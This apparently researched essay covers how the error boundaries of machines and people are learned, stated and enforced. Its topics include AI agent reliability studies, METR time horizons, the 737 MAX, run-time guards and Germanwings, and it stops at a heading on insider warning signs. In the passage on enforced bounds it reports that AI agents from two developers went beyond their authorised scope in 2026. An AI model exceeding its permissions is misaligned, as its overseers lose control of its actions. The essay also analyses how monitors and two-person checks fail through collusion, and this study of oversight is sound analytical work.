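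Human judgements of difficulty are sometimes a useful guide to what a model can do. *SciPredict* (2026) tested whether language models could predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences. Models did better on experiments that human experts had rated as easier and more feasible to predict. The experts' ratings also predicted the models' success better than the models' own ratings did. Specialists judging questions in their field may therefore predict a model's success much better than a casual user who generalises from its answer on one question to its performance on an unrelated one.

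### When the same task succeeds and then fails

An error boundary is harder to learn if it shifts from one attempt to the next. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this for agents, meaning language models that use software tools to carry out tasks. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general research tasks and simulated customer service. Each agent attempted every task five times.

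If p is the share of attempts that succeed, the agent's consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)².

An agent that succeeds at a task five times out of five scores 1 for predictability, and so does one that always fails, because both are equally easy to foresee. An agent that succeeds four times scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times scores only 0.04. Someone who tests that last agent once will probably see it succeed and may conclude that it can do the task.

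Outcome consistency was low across all the models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Many agents were also sensitive to how their instructions were worded. Between runs, agents tended to choose similar kinds of action but in a different order, so a supervisor watching one may not be able to predict its next step. For this reason, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends measuring an agent's behaviour over the whole task, not only its final result.

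Rabanser and colleagues tested two properties that an agent's stated confidence needs before a user can rely on it. Calibration means that the stated confidence matches the success rate, so answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. An agent that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which answers to check.

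Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Some of the apparent overconfidence came from faulty test tasks. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including some that marked right answers as wrong, and agents looked better calibrated once those tasks were removed. The results cover only two sets of tasks, and each set used only one way of connecting the models to their tools.

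Other evidence suggests that a model's confidence is useful but limited. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them, and most predicted which tasks they would solve better than chance. Confident wording is a weaker guide. According to *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), about 15% of the strongly worded answers from GPT-4o, now an old model, were wrong, and these answers were only slightly more accurate than its tentative ones.

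### Knowing how it works and knowing when it fails

Teaching people how a machine works can backfire as a way to correct their picture of its limits. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people with little experience of AI writing tools to write a job application letter with one. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant, and the other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it generated and filtered suggestions. The researchers had set the assistant to put a grammar or spelling mistake into two of every five suggestions.

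The people who saw the longer video understood the assistant better, as measured by a short quiz. But they accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters, and their finished letters contained more errors, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. They also tended to find the assistant easier to use. Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation made the assistant seem more competent, so people trusted it too much. Most participants in both groups had noticed that some suggestions contained mistakes, so being unaware of the mistakes can't explain the difference.

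The result is fragile. In a pilot with eight people, the group that saw the longer video accepted 11% of faulty suggestions, compared with 22% in the other group. In the main study, 67% of the people who saw the shorter video were native English speakers, compared with 42% of the others. The researchers found no sign that this difference explained who accepted faulty suggestions, but with only 48 participants they could easily have missed it. Independent ratings of the letters' relevance, flow and tone did not differ significantly between the groups. Some participants may also have reasonably cared more about finishing a letter than about perfect grammar.

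Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show that understanding a machine is useless. A separate step altered the assistant's suggestions at random, so knowing how it normally produced text couldn't help people identify the faulty ones. The StarCraft players, by contrast, learned which situations made their agent fail and could act on that knowledge. Rismani and colleagues also cite earlier research in which drivers who understood the logic of adaptive cruise control were better at overriding it than drivers who knew only its controls.

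An explanation may help only when it lets people predict failures, which would account for these findings. An operator who learns how a satellite receiver calculates its position may trust the ground vehicle more without steering it any better. If she learns that dense trees make the calculated position drift, she knows when to check the camera. No study has compared the two kinds of explanation on the same task, so this is an inference from different experiments.

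For writing tools, Rismani and colleagues would put less effort into explaining how the tool works and more into showing the quality of each suggestion as it appears. They also favour repeated prompts over a single lesson at the start, since the tool may change later. Druce and colleagues would sometimes change the machine instead, suggesting that a simpler, more consistent agent may make a better teammate than a more capable one whose failures people can't foresee.

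## How a system's limits are stated and enforced

Most people don't learn a machine's error boundary well from experience alone, so they depend on whoever tested it to find the limits and pass them on. A test team drives the ground vehicle under trees, an engineer works out how far its position estimate drifts, a writer puts the figure in the manual, and an instructor teaches it to the operator. The limit can get lost at any of these steps. Designers can also build the limit into the vehicle so that it stops when its position becomes too uncertain, whether or not the operator remembers the manual.

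### What an operating envelope contains

The National Academies committee wanted developers to show users the limits of an AI system's competence. A statement of those limits must include four kinds of information. The figures here for the ground vehicle are invented.

| Content | Example | Use to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Daylight, slopes under 15 degrees, a map less than a year old | Deciding whether to send the vehicle |
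| Error rates by type of case | Position off by 2 metres in the open, 50 under dense trees | Knowing where to check the camera |
| Failure behaviour | Without a satellite signal, it drives on by dead reckoning for one minute, then stops | Recognising a failure and knowing what the vehicle will do next |
| Signs of approach to the edge | The number of satellites in view falls below six | Taking over while there is still time |

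Conditions come first because the other entries are hard to interpret without them. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets US policy on AI for national security, defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions". It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended ones. A vehicle that never fails in daylight but always fails at night is reliable if its stated conditions are limited to daylight, but it is not robust.

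An average hides the differences between cases. If nine-tenths of the test driving was in open country and one-tenth in forest, the vehicle's average position error is 6.8 metres, which is far above its usual error in the open and far below its usual error in the forest. On a route that runs half through forest, the same vehicle's average error rises to 26 metres.

Estimating a separate error rate for each type of case requires enough tests of that type. Suppose the vehicle crosses 20 streams without getting stuck. If its true chance of getting stuck is p, the chance of 20 clean crossings is (1 − p)²⁰, which only falls below 5% when p is above about 14%. The test team therefore can't rule out that the vehicle gets stuck in one stream out of eight. The team would need about 300 clean crossings to lower that 14% limit to 1%. If an envelope gives an error rate without the number of tests behind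 it, readers may think the rate is better established than it is.

Tests also have to resemble the work. The National Academies committee describes software for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. Beede and colleagues, who studied the clinics, traced the problem to conditions that appeared only in the field. Even a well-tested operating envelope can become outdated through concept drift, a change in the relationship between a system's inputs and the right outputs. The committee's example is a target-recognition system trained on images from one region and used in another. The committee recommended tracking drift and keeping a repository where users report unexpected behaviour, so that developers also learn from operators.

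The time horizon is a widely used measure of an AI agent's limits. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures how long human experts take to complete a set of tasks, then fits a curve relating that time to an agent's chance of success. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, at 16 hours or more for 50% success and about 3 hours for 80%. A user with the factory game's 80% threshold should therefore hand over tasks of up to about 3 hours.

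The curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, which makes the odds of success

p/(1 − p) = (H/t)ᵏ,

where t is the length of the task, H is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls off. Taking H as exactly 16 hours and the 80% horizon as 3 gives k ≈ 0.83. The model would then succeed at about 91% of one-hour tasks, and only tasks of roughly four minutes would reach 99%. If the true 50% horizon is longer than 16 hours, the curve is flatter and the 99% figure is shorter still. This is an extrapolation well beyond what METR measured, but it shows how little a 50% figure tells someone who needs near certainty.

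METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks are that long, so one more success would move a model's score on them by 20 percentage points. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is also uncertain, because other reasonable ways of fitting the curve mostly lower recent 50% horizons and often raise 80% ones, according to a March analysis by METR (2026). A January post by METR (2026) explains that the horizon measures how much human labour a task would take, although it is commonly misread as the length of time an agent can work alone. The horizon also averages over different kinds of task, so a user with a particular job in mind still needs a breakdown by task type.

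### The 737 MAX

Pilots of Boeing's 737 MAX did not know about one of the aircraft's functions, and the designers of that function were wrong about how pilots would respond to it. Lion Air flight 610 crashed on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors. If that sensor's reading stayed high, MCAS could push the nose down again five seconds after the pilot had trimmed it back up. In both accidents the sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose of a normally climbing aircraft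 towards the ground.

Boeing assumed that if MCAS acted when it shouldn't, pilots would recognise the problem, pull back on the controls, trim against it and, if necessary, follow an existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which ends with cutting off the electric trim. It therefore rated the hazard as "major", below the two most serious categories. In a 2019 report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance*, the NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests had moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but had not reproduced the false sensor reading that would cause the movement. A false reading also sets off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall, and alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the airline crews had several problems to diagnose at once instead of the one the test pilots faced.

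A 2012 simulator session had suggested that the assumption was weak. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic, according to the final report of the US House transportation committee (2020). The committee also found that Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 2016 to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and that the FAA agreed. Boeing reasoned that crews wouldn't need to know about MCAS because they would handle its failure like any other runaway stabiliser. The omission and the hazard rating therefore relied on the same untested assumption about how pilots would respond.

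The Lion Air aircraft had shown the fault the evening before it crashed. Another crew, with an extra pilot in the cockpit, cut off the electric trim and landed safely. They recorded some of the alerts in the maintenance log but left out the stick shaker and their use of the cut-off switches, according to Indonesia's final accident report (2019), so the next crew never learned the two facts that would have helped them most. The captain of the next flight trimmed the nose back up more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who trimmed less, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

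After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA sent airlines a description of the failure and pointed them to the runaway-stabiliser procedure. The Ethiopian Airlines crew cut off the electric trim, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. The flight data show the electric trim working again shortly before the crash, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. The NTSB objected that Ethiopia's final report included too little about the crew's actions, and held that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures of the time. Even if that is right, Boeing's safety assessment had relied on crews responding correctly amid several alarms, and two of the three crews that met the failure did not recover.

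The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020 with changes to the aircraft and pilot training. MCAS now compares the two sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once for each steep-angle event, and its strength is limited so that the pilots can always counter it with the control column. Pilots also practise the failure in a simulator.

### When the machine rates itself

The operator would need to remember less if the machine could report its limits as it worked. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, surveys ways of doing this. His example is an unmanned ground vehicle that must leave a road network while evading a pursuer that ground sensors detect only occasionally. The operator doesn't know how the vehicle plans its route, but can ask for its estimated chance of escape and tell it to drive more cautiously. The vehicle might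 also report halfway that the mission isn't going as expected.

Israelsen calls these reports assurances, which he defines as any property or behaviour of a machine that raises or lowers a user's trust in it. The definition includes displays that are reassuring but wrong, so designers have to compare what the machine reports with how its missions turn out. Israelsen noted that many researchers built assurances without studying trust, so it was unclear how well they worked in practice.

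A machine can report its competence in two ways. It can state a limit set by earlier tests, such as "slopes up to 15 degrees", or it can calculate a confidence for each case. Calculated confidence covers far more situations, but it is least reliable on unfamiliar inputs, where the operator needs it most.

Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose the vehicle's camera software sorts the ground ahead into track, grass or trees. It gives each class k a score z_k and turns the scores into probabilities:

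p_k = e^(z_k) ÷ (sum of e^(z_j) over all classes j).

The software's probabilities for track, grass and trees always add up to 1, so none is left over for something that was not in its training data. If the camera shows a flooded ditch, which looks somewhat like a track, the scores might be 4 for track, 1 for grass and 0 for trees. The software then reports "track" with 94% confidence, which means only that a track fits much better than grass or trees.

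In *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (2015), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune generated images that looked like static or abstract patterns to people, but that a leading image classifier labelled as familiar objects with over 99% confidence. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia and colleagues compared several methods for calibrating a model's confidence, or matching it to the model's accuracy, using test data that differed more and more from the training data. Every method's calibration got worse as the difference grew. Good calibration on familiar data was also a poor guide to calibration on unfamiliar data, so a test team can't certify a confidence display by checking it under ordinary conditions.

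Some designers add a separate check on whether an input resembles the training data. Others measure the conditions directly, for example with a light sensor that detects when it is too dark for the vehicle's camera, but this works only for conditions someone anticipated. Refusing doubtful cases also has drawbacks. The eye-disease software in Thailand rejected images as too poor in quality to grade, including more than a fifth of those that Beede and colleagues counted. Nurses often had to take the images in badly lit rooms, and patients whose images were rejected faced a trip to a specialist elsewhere.

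Tampering can make a system's assessment of its own reliability useless. A counterfeit satellite signal is often stronger than the real one, so a receiver may report an excellent fix while the position it gives is wrong.

### Guards that act at the edge

A run-time guard checks a system's limits independently of the main system. Lui Sha, a computer scientist, set out the basic design in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller, which may be too complicated to verify, runs the machine most of the time. A simple monitor checks whether the machine is within its limits and, if it is about to exceed them, switches control to a simple backup controller that can keep the machine safe. Engineers have to verify only the monitor, the switch and the backup. The complex controller's mistakes may then waste time or fuel, but they shouldn't cause the kinds of accident the guard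 covers.

The monitor has to switch while the backup can still recover. If the ground vehicle's backup controller simply brakes, the monitor needs to trigger it at a distance from the ditch of at least

d = vτ + v²/(2a),

where v is speed, τ is the delay before the brakes act, and a is the deceleration. At 5 metres a second, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared, d is 7.5 metres. At half the speed it is 2.5 metres. A threshold calculated this way avoids some of the trouble with rigid alarms, which trip too early at low speed or too late at high speed.

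The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have a system meant to keep pilots from flying into the ground. It continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If the pilot is about to run out of room to recover, perhaps after passing out in a hard turn, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and then gives control back. Its designers made it wait until almost the last moment so it wouldn't interfere with pilots flying low on purpose.

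A monitor that enforces limits has an operating envelope too. On wet grass the ground vehicle may brake only half as hard, so it needs 12.5 metres to stop instead of 7.5. If the monitor locates the ditch by comparing a map with a satellite position that is off by 40 metres, it may brake where there is no ditch or not brake at all. A monitor that measures the ground ahead with its own laser avoids that error, and falsifying the satellite signal doesn't affect it.

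### Whether bounds can replace prediction

Some engineers think enforced bounds make it largely unnecessary to predict what a complex system will do. Their best argument is that nobody can predict the behavior of many modern systems. A neural network has too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all, its errors may follow no rule that a person could learn, and the next update may change which inputs cause errors. A guard that keeps the vehicle out of the ditch works the same way whether the vehicle veers because of a known limit, an unknown limit, a fault or a hijacked controller. It reacts in milliseconds and doesn't depend on anyone staying alert. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to advanced AI. It proposes that developers write down a model of the world and a specification of what counts as safe, then have a verifier check that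 an AI system's actions satisfy the specification.

Skeptics point out that a guard can only enforce a bound on something it can measure. It can measure a vehicle's distance to a ditch, but it can't tell whether a doctor's software has misjudged a patient, because a monitor that could would be a better diagnostic system than the one it was guarding. A system can also fail in many ways while staying within its bounds. For example, a vehicle can avoid every collision and still deliver its supplies to the wrong village.

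The MAX also supports this side. MCAS was a simple automatic function that took over near a limit, and one bad sensor made it dangerous. A guard also adds to the machine behaviour that people have to understand. A driver who doesn't know that the vehicle brakes by itself may mistake the braking for a fault and switch the guard off.

Bounds can also become unclear when circumstances change. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis, describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. A map boundary could keep the drones inside the search area, but it wouldn't establish whether a lone tank there is still one of the targets the commander approved.

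Enforced limits can largely replace knowledge of where a system fails when sensors can measure the danger, a safe state such as "stopped" exists, and the machine can reach it in time. People then need to predict only the mechanism that enforces the limit, which is much easier than predicting the rest of the system. An aircraft in flight cannot safely stop, and no sensor can measure when advice becomes harmful, so in those cases people still need to know where the system goes wrong. Language-model agents fall somewhere between these cases. Developers can restrict which files and networks an agent may reach, though in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had gone beyond their authorised scope. Permissions also do not prevent bad decisions about actions the agent is allowed to take.

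### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act makes much of the operating envelope a legal requirement for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing.

Article 13 requires the provider to give users instructions that cover the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, and foreseeable circumstances that could lower that accuracy or create risks. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give its performance for particular groups of people, so a single average may not satisfy the law. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice anomalies, override its output, stop it safely, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, including resistance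 to attempts to alter its behaviour through manipulated inputs or training data. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, so it allows run-time guards but does not require them.

The Act doesn't set a figure for "appropriate" accuracy, and Article 13 doesn't explicitly require that users be warned as a system nears the edge of its envelope. None of the three articles applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as lifts. Aircraft come under separate aviation law, and the Act exempts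 systems used only for military purposes.

The main rule for American weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in force since January 25, 2023. It applies to autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated, and to semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has chosen. Both must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Developers must test the weapons in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt. A weapon must complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get operator input before continuing. Operators must have controls they can readily understand, feedback on the weapon's status, and clear procedures for turning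 functions on and off.

Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The people who authorise or operate a weapon must do so with care and in line with the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement (US Department of Defense, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023).

The directive leaves "appropriate levels" undefined. As Just Security recounts, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon and the setting. Some limits are therefore set by procedure. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole attack by themselves, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator has to approve each strike. A commander can relax a procedural limit much faster than an engineer can redesign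 a drone, so anyone working alongside such a weapon needs to know which rule is currently in force.

The White House memorandum, which President Trump signed on June 5, 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. That period ended on September 3, and the 2023 text remains in force until the Pentagon issues a replacement. The memorandum also directs agencies to prevent suppliers from materially modifying an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If agencies enforce this, a supplier could no longer shift such a system's error boundary with an unannounced update, although the approving office would still have to tell the operators about approved changes.

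Rules like these depend on someone monitoring a system after it enters service. In 2022 the National Academies committee found that the Defense Department had no arrangement for regularly checking fielded AI for drift, or for telling operators how well a system suited their problem. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each involved with a different military AI project. Three didn't know whether their projects would be continuously monitored after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But six of the officials had already identified risks in using their systems in the field. The Pentagon division that helps teach staff the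 department's AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts.

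## Human teammates: known limits, impairment and deliberate sabotage

A person's limits are harder to write down than a ground vehicle's. An airline can cap a pilot's hours and send him to a doctor every year, but his fitness changes from day to day. He may not notice that he is tired or confused, and he can hide his intentions. Airline crews therefore work in ways that let each pilot see when the other has stopped behaving normally.

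### Procedures, callouts and challenges

In an airliner, one pilot flies and the other monitors. FAA's *AC 120-71A* (2003) dropped the label "pilot not flying" because accident data and pilots' experience showed how important monitoring is. The monitoring pilot needs to know what should happen next, so SKYbrary's *SE002* (2022), a summary of FAA guidance, describes standard procedures as the foundation of the crew's shared mental model. With these procedures, a captain knows when a first officer she has never met should ask for the landing gear. If he is late with that and two other steps, she has a reason to suspect fatigue.

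Callouts expose confusion in the same way. At many airlines, one pilot announces when the aircraft is 1,000 feet from the altitude where it should level off, and the other confirms it. A wrong or missing reply exposes a misunderstanding before the aircraft overshoots. The captain in the simulated fuel leak asked a vague question and got an honest but useless answer. A callout avoids this problem because it includes a specific value and has a fixed reply.

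Stated tolerances define how large a deviation must be before a colleague speaks up. Under a common rule for landing in cloud, the crew breaks off the approach if, from 1,000 feet above the airport, the aircraft flies more than 20 knots above its reference speed or descends faster than 1,000 feet a minute. The monitoring pilot doesn't have to work out why her colleague is too fast to speak up. But continuing an approach outside these limits reveals little about a particular pilot if most pilots do the same. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, found that crews broke off only about 3% of unstable approaches.

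The International Civil Aviation Organization's *Manual of Civil Aviation Medicine* advises pilots to suspect incapacity if a colleague fails to respond properly to two spoken communications, or to one about a significant deviation. The pilot who spoke can then take control. The rule is meant for cases where the incapacitated pilot is still sitting upright with his eyes open, and his colleague might otherwise spend a minute wondering whether he is just concentrating. It also helps a junior pilot take over from a captain, because she doesn't have to diagnose him first. The rule can't detect a pilot who means harm and answers normally.

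A first officer flying an aircraft near Dublin in 2022 became incapacitated about three minutes after take-off. The commander took over, declared an emergency and landed normally, according to the Irish investigators' report, AAIU's *Serious Incident involving a Embraer E175-200 STD* (2024). Monitoring doesn't always work this well. ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, names Colgan Air 3407, Air France 447 and Asiana 214 as accidents in which crews failed to notice and respond to a critical event.

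The challenge rule also needs a second pilot within earshot. *Technical report IN-001/2024* (2024), from Spain's accident investigation body CIAIAC, describes a flight on February 17, 2024, when the captain of a Lufthansa A321 with 205 people aboard left the cockpit for the lavatory. The co-pilot had seemed able and alert, but 36 seconds after the door closed he suffered a sudden, severe incapacitation. He pushed a rudder pedal with a force of 488 newtons. The autopilot stayed on, although the aircraft scholar Dieter Scholz, in comments on the report, puts that force in the range that can disconnect it. An air traffic controller called the aircraft three times without an answer, then heard another Lufthansa aircraft on the next controller's frequency and mistook it for this one.

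The captain came back after about eight minutes. He tried the normal door code five times, thinking at first that he had mistyped it or that the co-pilot was busy. He then used the emergency code. The co-pilot, pale and sweating, opened the door by hand. The captain took control ten minutes after the incapacitation began and landed safely in Madrid. The incapacitation was caused by a medical condition that neither the co-pilot nor his examiners had known about.

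### Germanwings Flight 9525

On March 24, 2015, a Germanwings A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. The BEA, France's air accident investigator, concluded in *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016) that the co-pilot had crashed it deliberately. He had recovered from a severe depression in 2009 and flew under a medical waiver that would lapse if the depression returned. In December 2014 he became ill again, possibly with a psychotic depression. Several people knew part of his medical history.

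| Who | What they knew |
|---|---|
| Aviation medical examiners | The earlier depression. They saw no sign of a relapse at yearly examinations, the last in July 2014 |
| Private doctors | The new illness. One diagnosed a possible psychosis two weeks before the crash and recommended hospital treatment |
| Germanwings | Some of his sick leave, but not the new diagnosis |
| Pilots who flew with him | Nothing that worried them |

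A sick note covered the day of the crash, but Germanwings never received it. The doctors probably assumed that the co-pilot would stay at home. Under German law, they faced up to a year in prison for breaching confidentiality, and the law did not clearly define its exception for "imminent danger". The co-pilot had borrowed about €41,000 for his training and had no insurance against losing his income if he became unfit to fly. He had flown on 35 days in the previous three months and been ill six times. But airline pilots may fly only a few times with the same colleague, so few of his colleagues could have noticed a gradual change.

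He gave one outward sign that morning, on the flight to Barcelona. While the captain was out of the cockpit, he repeatedly set the target altitude to 100 feet, the lowest possible value. This did not affect the descent because of the autopilot's mode at the time. BEA thought it might have been a rehearsal. The aircraft transmitted its selected altitude to the ground, but French controllers' screens did not yet display it.

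On the return flight the captain left the cockpit at 9:30. Within half a minute the co-pilot selected 100 feet again, this time in a mode that made the aircraft descend.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, regulators had required cockpit doors that could resist gunfire and forced entry. The A320's lock also gave the crew a way in if a pilot passed out. Entering an emergency code sounded a buzzer in the cockpit for 15 seconds, and if nobody inside responded, the door unlocked for five seconds. The rule for unanswered challenges works in much the same way. But a pilot inside could move a switch to LOCK, which kept the door shut and disabled the keypad for five minutes, and he could do this repeatedly. Without that switch, a hijacker could have got in by forcing a flight attendant to reveal the code. The designers had not planned for an attack by the pilot inside.

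About four minutes after leaving the cockpit, the captain first asked to be let back in. The cockpit recorder picked up one ordinary buzz, then calls from the cabin, knocking and finally violent blows on the door. The investigators couldn't identify the sound of the lock switch, so the recording doesn't show when the co-pilot used it. Civil controllers called the aircraft eleven times and the French air defence called three times. The aircraft hit the mountain about ten minutes after it began to descend.

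The same kind of door had helped a JetBlue crew in 2012. Their captain began talking incoherently about religion, told the first officer that they weren't going to Las Vegas, and walked out of the cockpit. The first officer brought in an off-duty captain, and passengers restrained the first captain when he tried to get back in. But a locked door also keeps others out when the dangerous pilot is inside. BEA considered fingerprint access, a key for the departing pilot and a lavatory inside the secure area, but recommended none of them. It judged that intruders were the greater threat and that each change would weaken security or add cost for little security benefit.

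The crash also undermined a calculation in aviation medicine. The "1% rule" tolerates about a 1% chance per year that a pilot will become incapacitated. A year has nearly 10⁴ hours, so the hourly risk is about 10⁻⁶. The rule assumes that only a tenth of flying time is critical and that the other pilot will save the aircraft in 99 of 100 critical cases, which gives

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flying hour.

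If the pilot is trying to crash and has locked his colleague out, the factor of 0.01 no longer applies. To keep the same level of safety, the yearly risk would have to be 0.01% or lower. BEA suggested this limit for mental disorders that could lead to a deliberate crash, but doubted that doctors could achieve it. A pilot who intends harm can also choose when to act, so the factor of 0.1 arguably no longer applies either, and the limit falls to 0.001%.

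### Two people in the cockpit

Three days after the crash, the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA) recommended in *SIB 2015-04* (2015) that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, or find an equivalent safeguard. When one pilot went to the lavatory, a flight attendant would usually come in. The attendant could open the door for the returning pilot, and BEA thought that another person's presence might interrupt the narrowed thinking common in suicidal people.

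A second pilot can't be relied on to stop a colleague from crashing a plane deliberately. The BEA, France's air accident investigator, found 12 events since 1980 in which a crew member had crashed deliberately, might have done so, or had endangered a flight because of a mental disorder. In two of them, a second pilot was at the controls and couldn't prevent the crash. In 1982, a Japan Airlines captain pushed the control column forward with both hands while his co-pilot pulled back, and 24 people died. In 1994, a Royal Air Maroc captain flew his plane into the ground, killing 44.

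Pilots disliked the recommendation to keep two people in the cockpit. The European pilots' association, the ECA, objected in *Minimum Occupancy of the Flight Deck* (2016) that it had not come from a structured risk assessment. When the regulator, EASA, surveyed opinion, 86% of the answers came from individual pilots, so the agency also analysed a weighted sample of 268 answers. Of these, 81 found the measure effective and appropriate, 165 didn't and 22 had no opinion (*Summary of survey results on "Assessment of effectiveness of 2-persons-in-the-cockpit recommendation"*, 2016). The most common worry was security, because the door opens more often and another person enters the cockpit. EASA cautioned that the sample might not represent the industry, and an opinion survey couldn't show whether the measure worked. A European task force had found no reported incident caused by an attendant in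 the cockpit.

In July 2016 the agency loosened its advice and let each airline decide after assessing its own risks, including how it screened and supported its pilots. OPSGROUP (2016), a network for flight operators, doubted that the attendants were ready for the job, because many had learned to open the cockpit door in a five-minute exercise and then forgotten how. AirlineGeeks' *A321 Flew 10 Minutes With No Pilot Supervision* (2025) reports that Lufthansa had required a second person but later changed its procedure.

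EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026), issued on May 18, reverses the agency's position and again recommends keeping two people in the cockpit at all times. It cites the Lufthansa incident and experience in the United States, China and Japan, where the practice is mandatory. The main aim now is to avoid leaving an incapacitated pilot alone, and an attendant is much better placed to deal with incapacitation than with a suicidal pilot. The attendant is to work the door, keep the pilot free of distractions and know when to raise the alarm. The advice still isn't binding, and an airline can do without the second person if it demonstrates equivalent safety another way.

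### The two-person rule for nuclear weapons

The US armed forces' two-person rule forbids leaving one person alone with a nuclear weapon. It requires at least two authorised people, "each capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized procedures" in the task at hand. In a missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys together, at positions too far apart for one person to reach both. Banks use the same idea when they fit vaults with two combinations, as do software companies when they require a second engineer to approve each change.

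These arrangements are stronger than the cockpit rule because nothing happens until both people act, whereas a pilot can change the altitude without the attendant's help.

If one officer in a thousand would take part in sabotage, and partners are independent of each other, the chance that both would is one in a million. If a willing officer could persuade one partner in ten, the chance rises to one in ten thousand, a hundred times higher. The two-person rule therefore depends heavily on how independent the two people are.

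Collusion is the obvious way for mutual monitoring to fail. Two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her together in 1984. In 2014 the US Air Force found that about 90 missile officers at one base had cheated on proficiency tests or known about it. The cheating was far less serious than sabotage, but people who should have reported each other had stayed silent. Frequent changes of partner make collusion harder, but they also leave each person less familiar with the other's normal behaviour, which is part of why nobody at Germanwings noticed anything.

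People's checks can also stop being independent without any bad intent, when each person relies on the others' checks. In August 2007, airmen in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six cruise missiles carrying nuclear warheads onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Several teams had handled the missiles, and none had checked them properly. Nobody realised the warheads were missing from storage for about 36 hours.

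The second person must also recognise a wrong act. A missile officer has the same training as her partner, but a flight attendant who watches a pilot turn the altitude knob may not know whether 100 feet is a sensible setting. The European advice realistically asks for training in how to respond to "obvious" incapacitation, but a flight attendant would probably not notice a deliberate act that looks like ordinary flying.

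### Warning signs in insider cases

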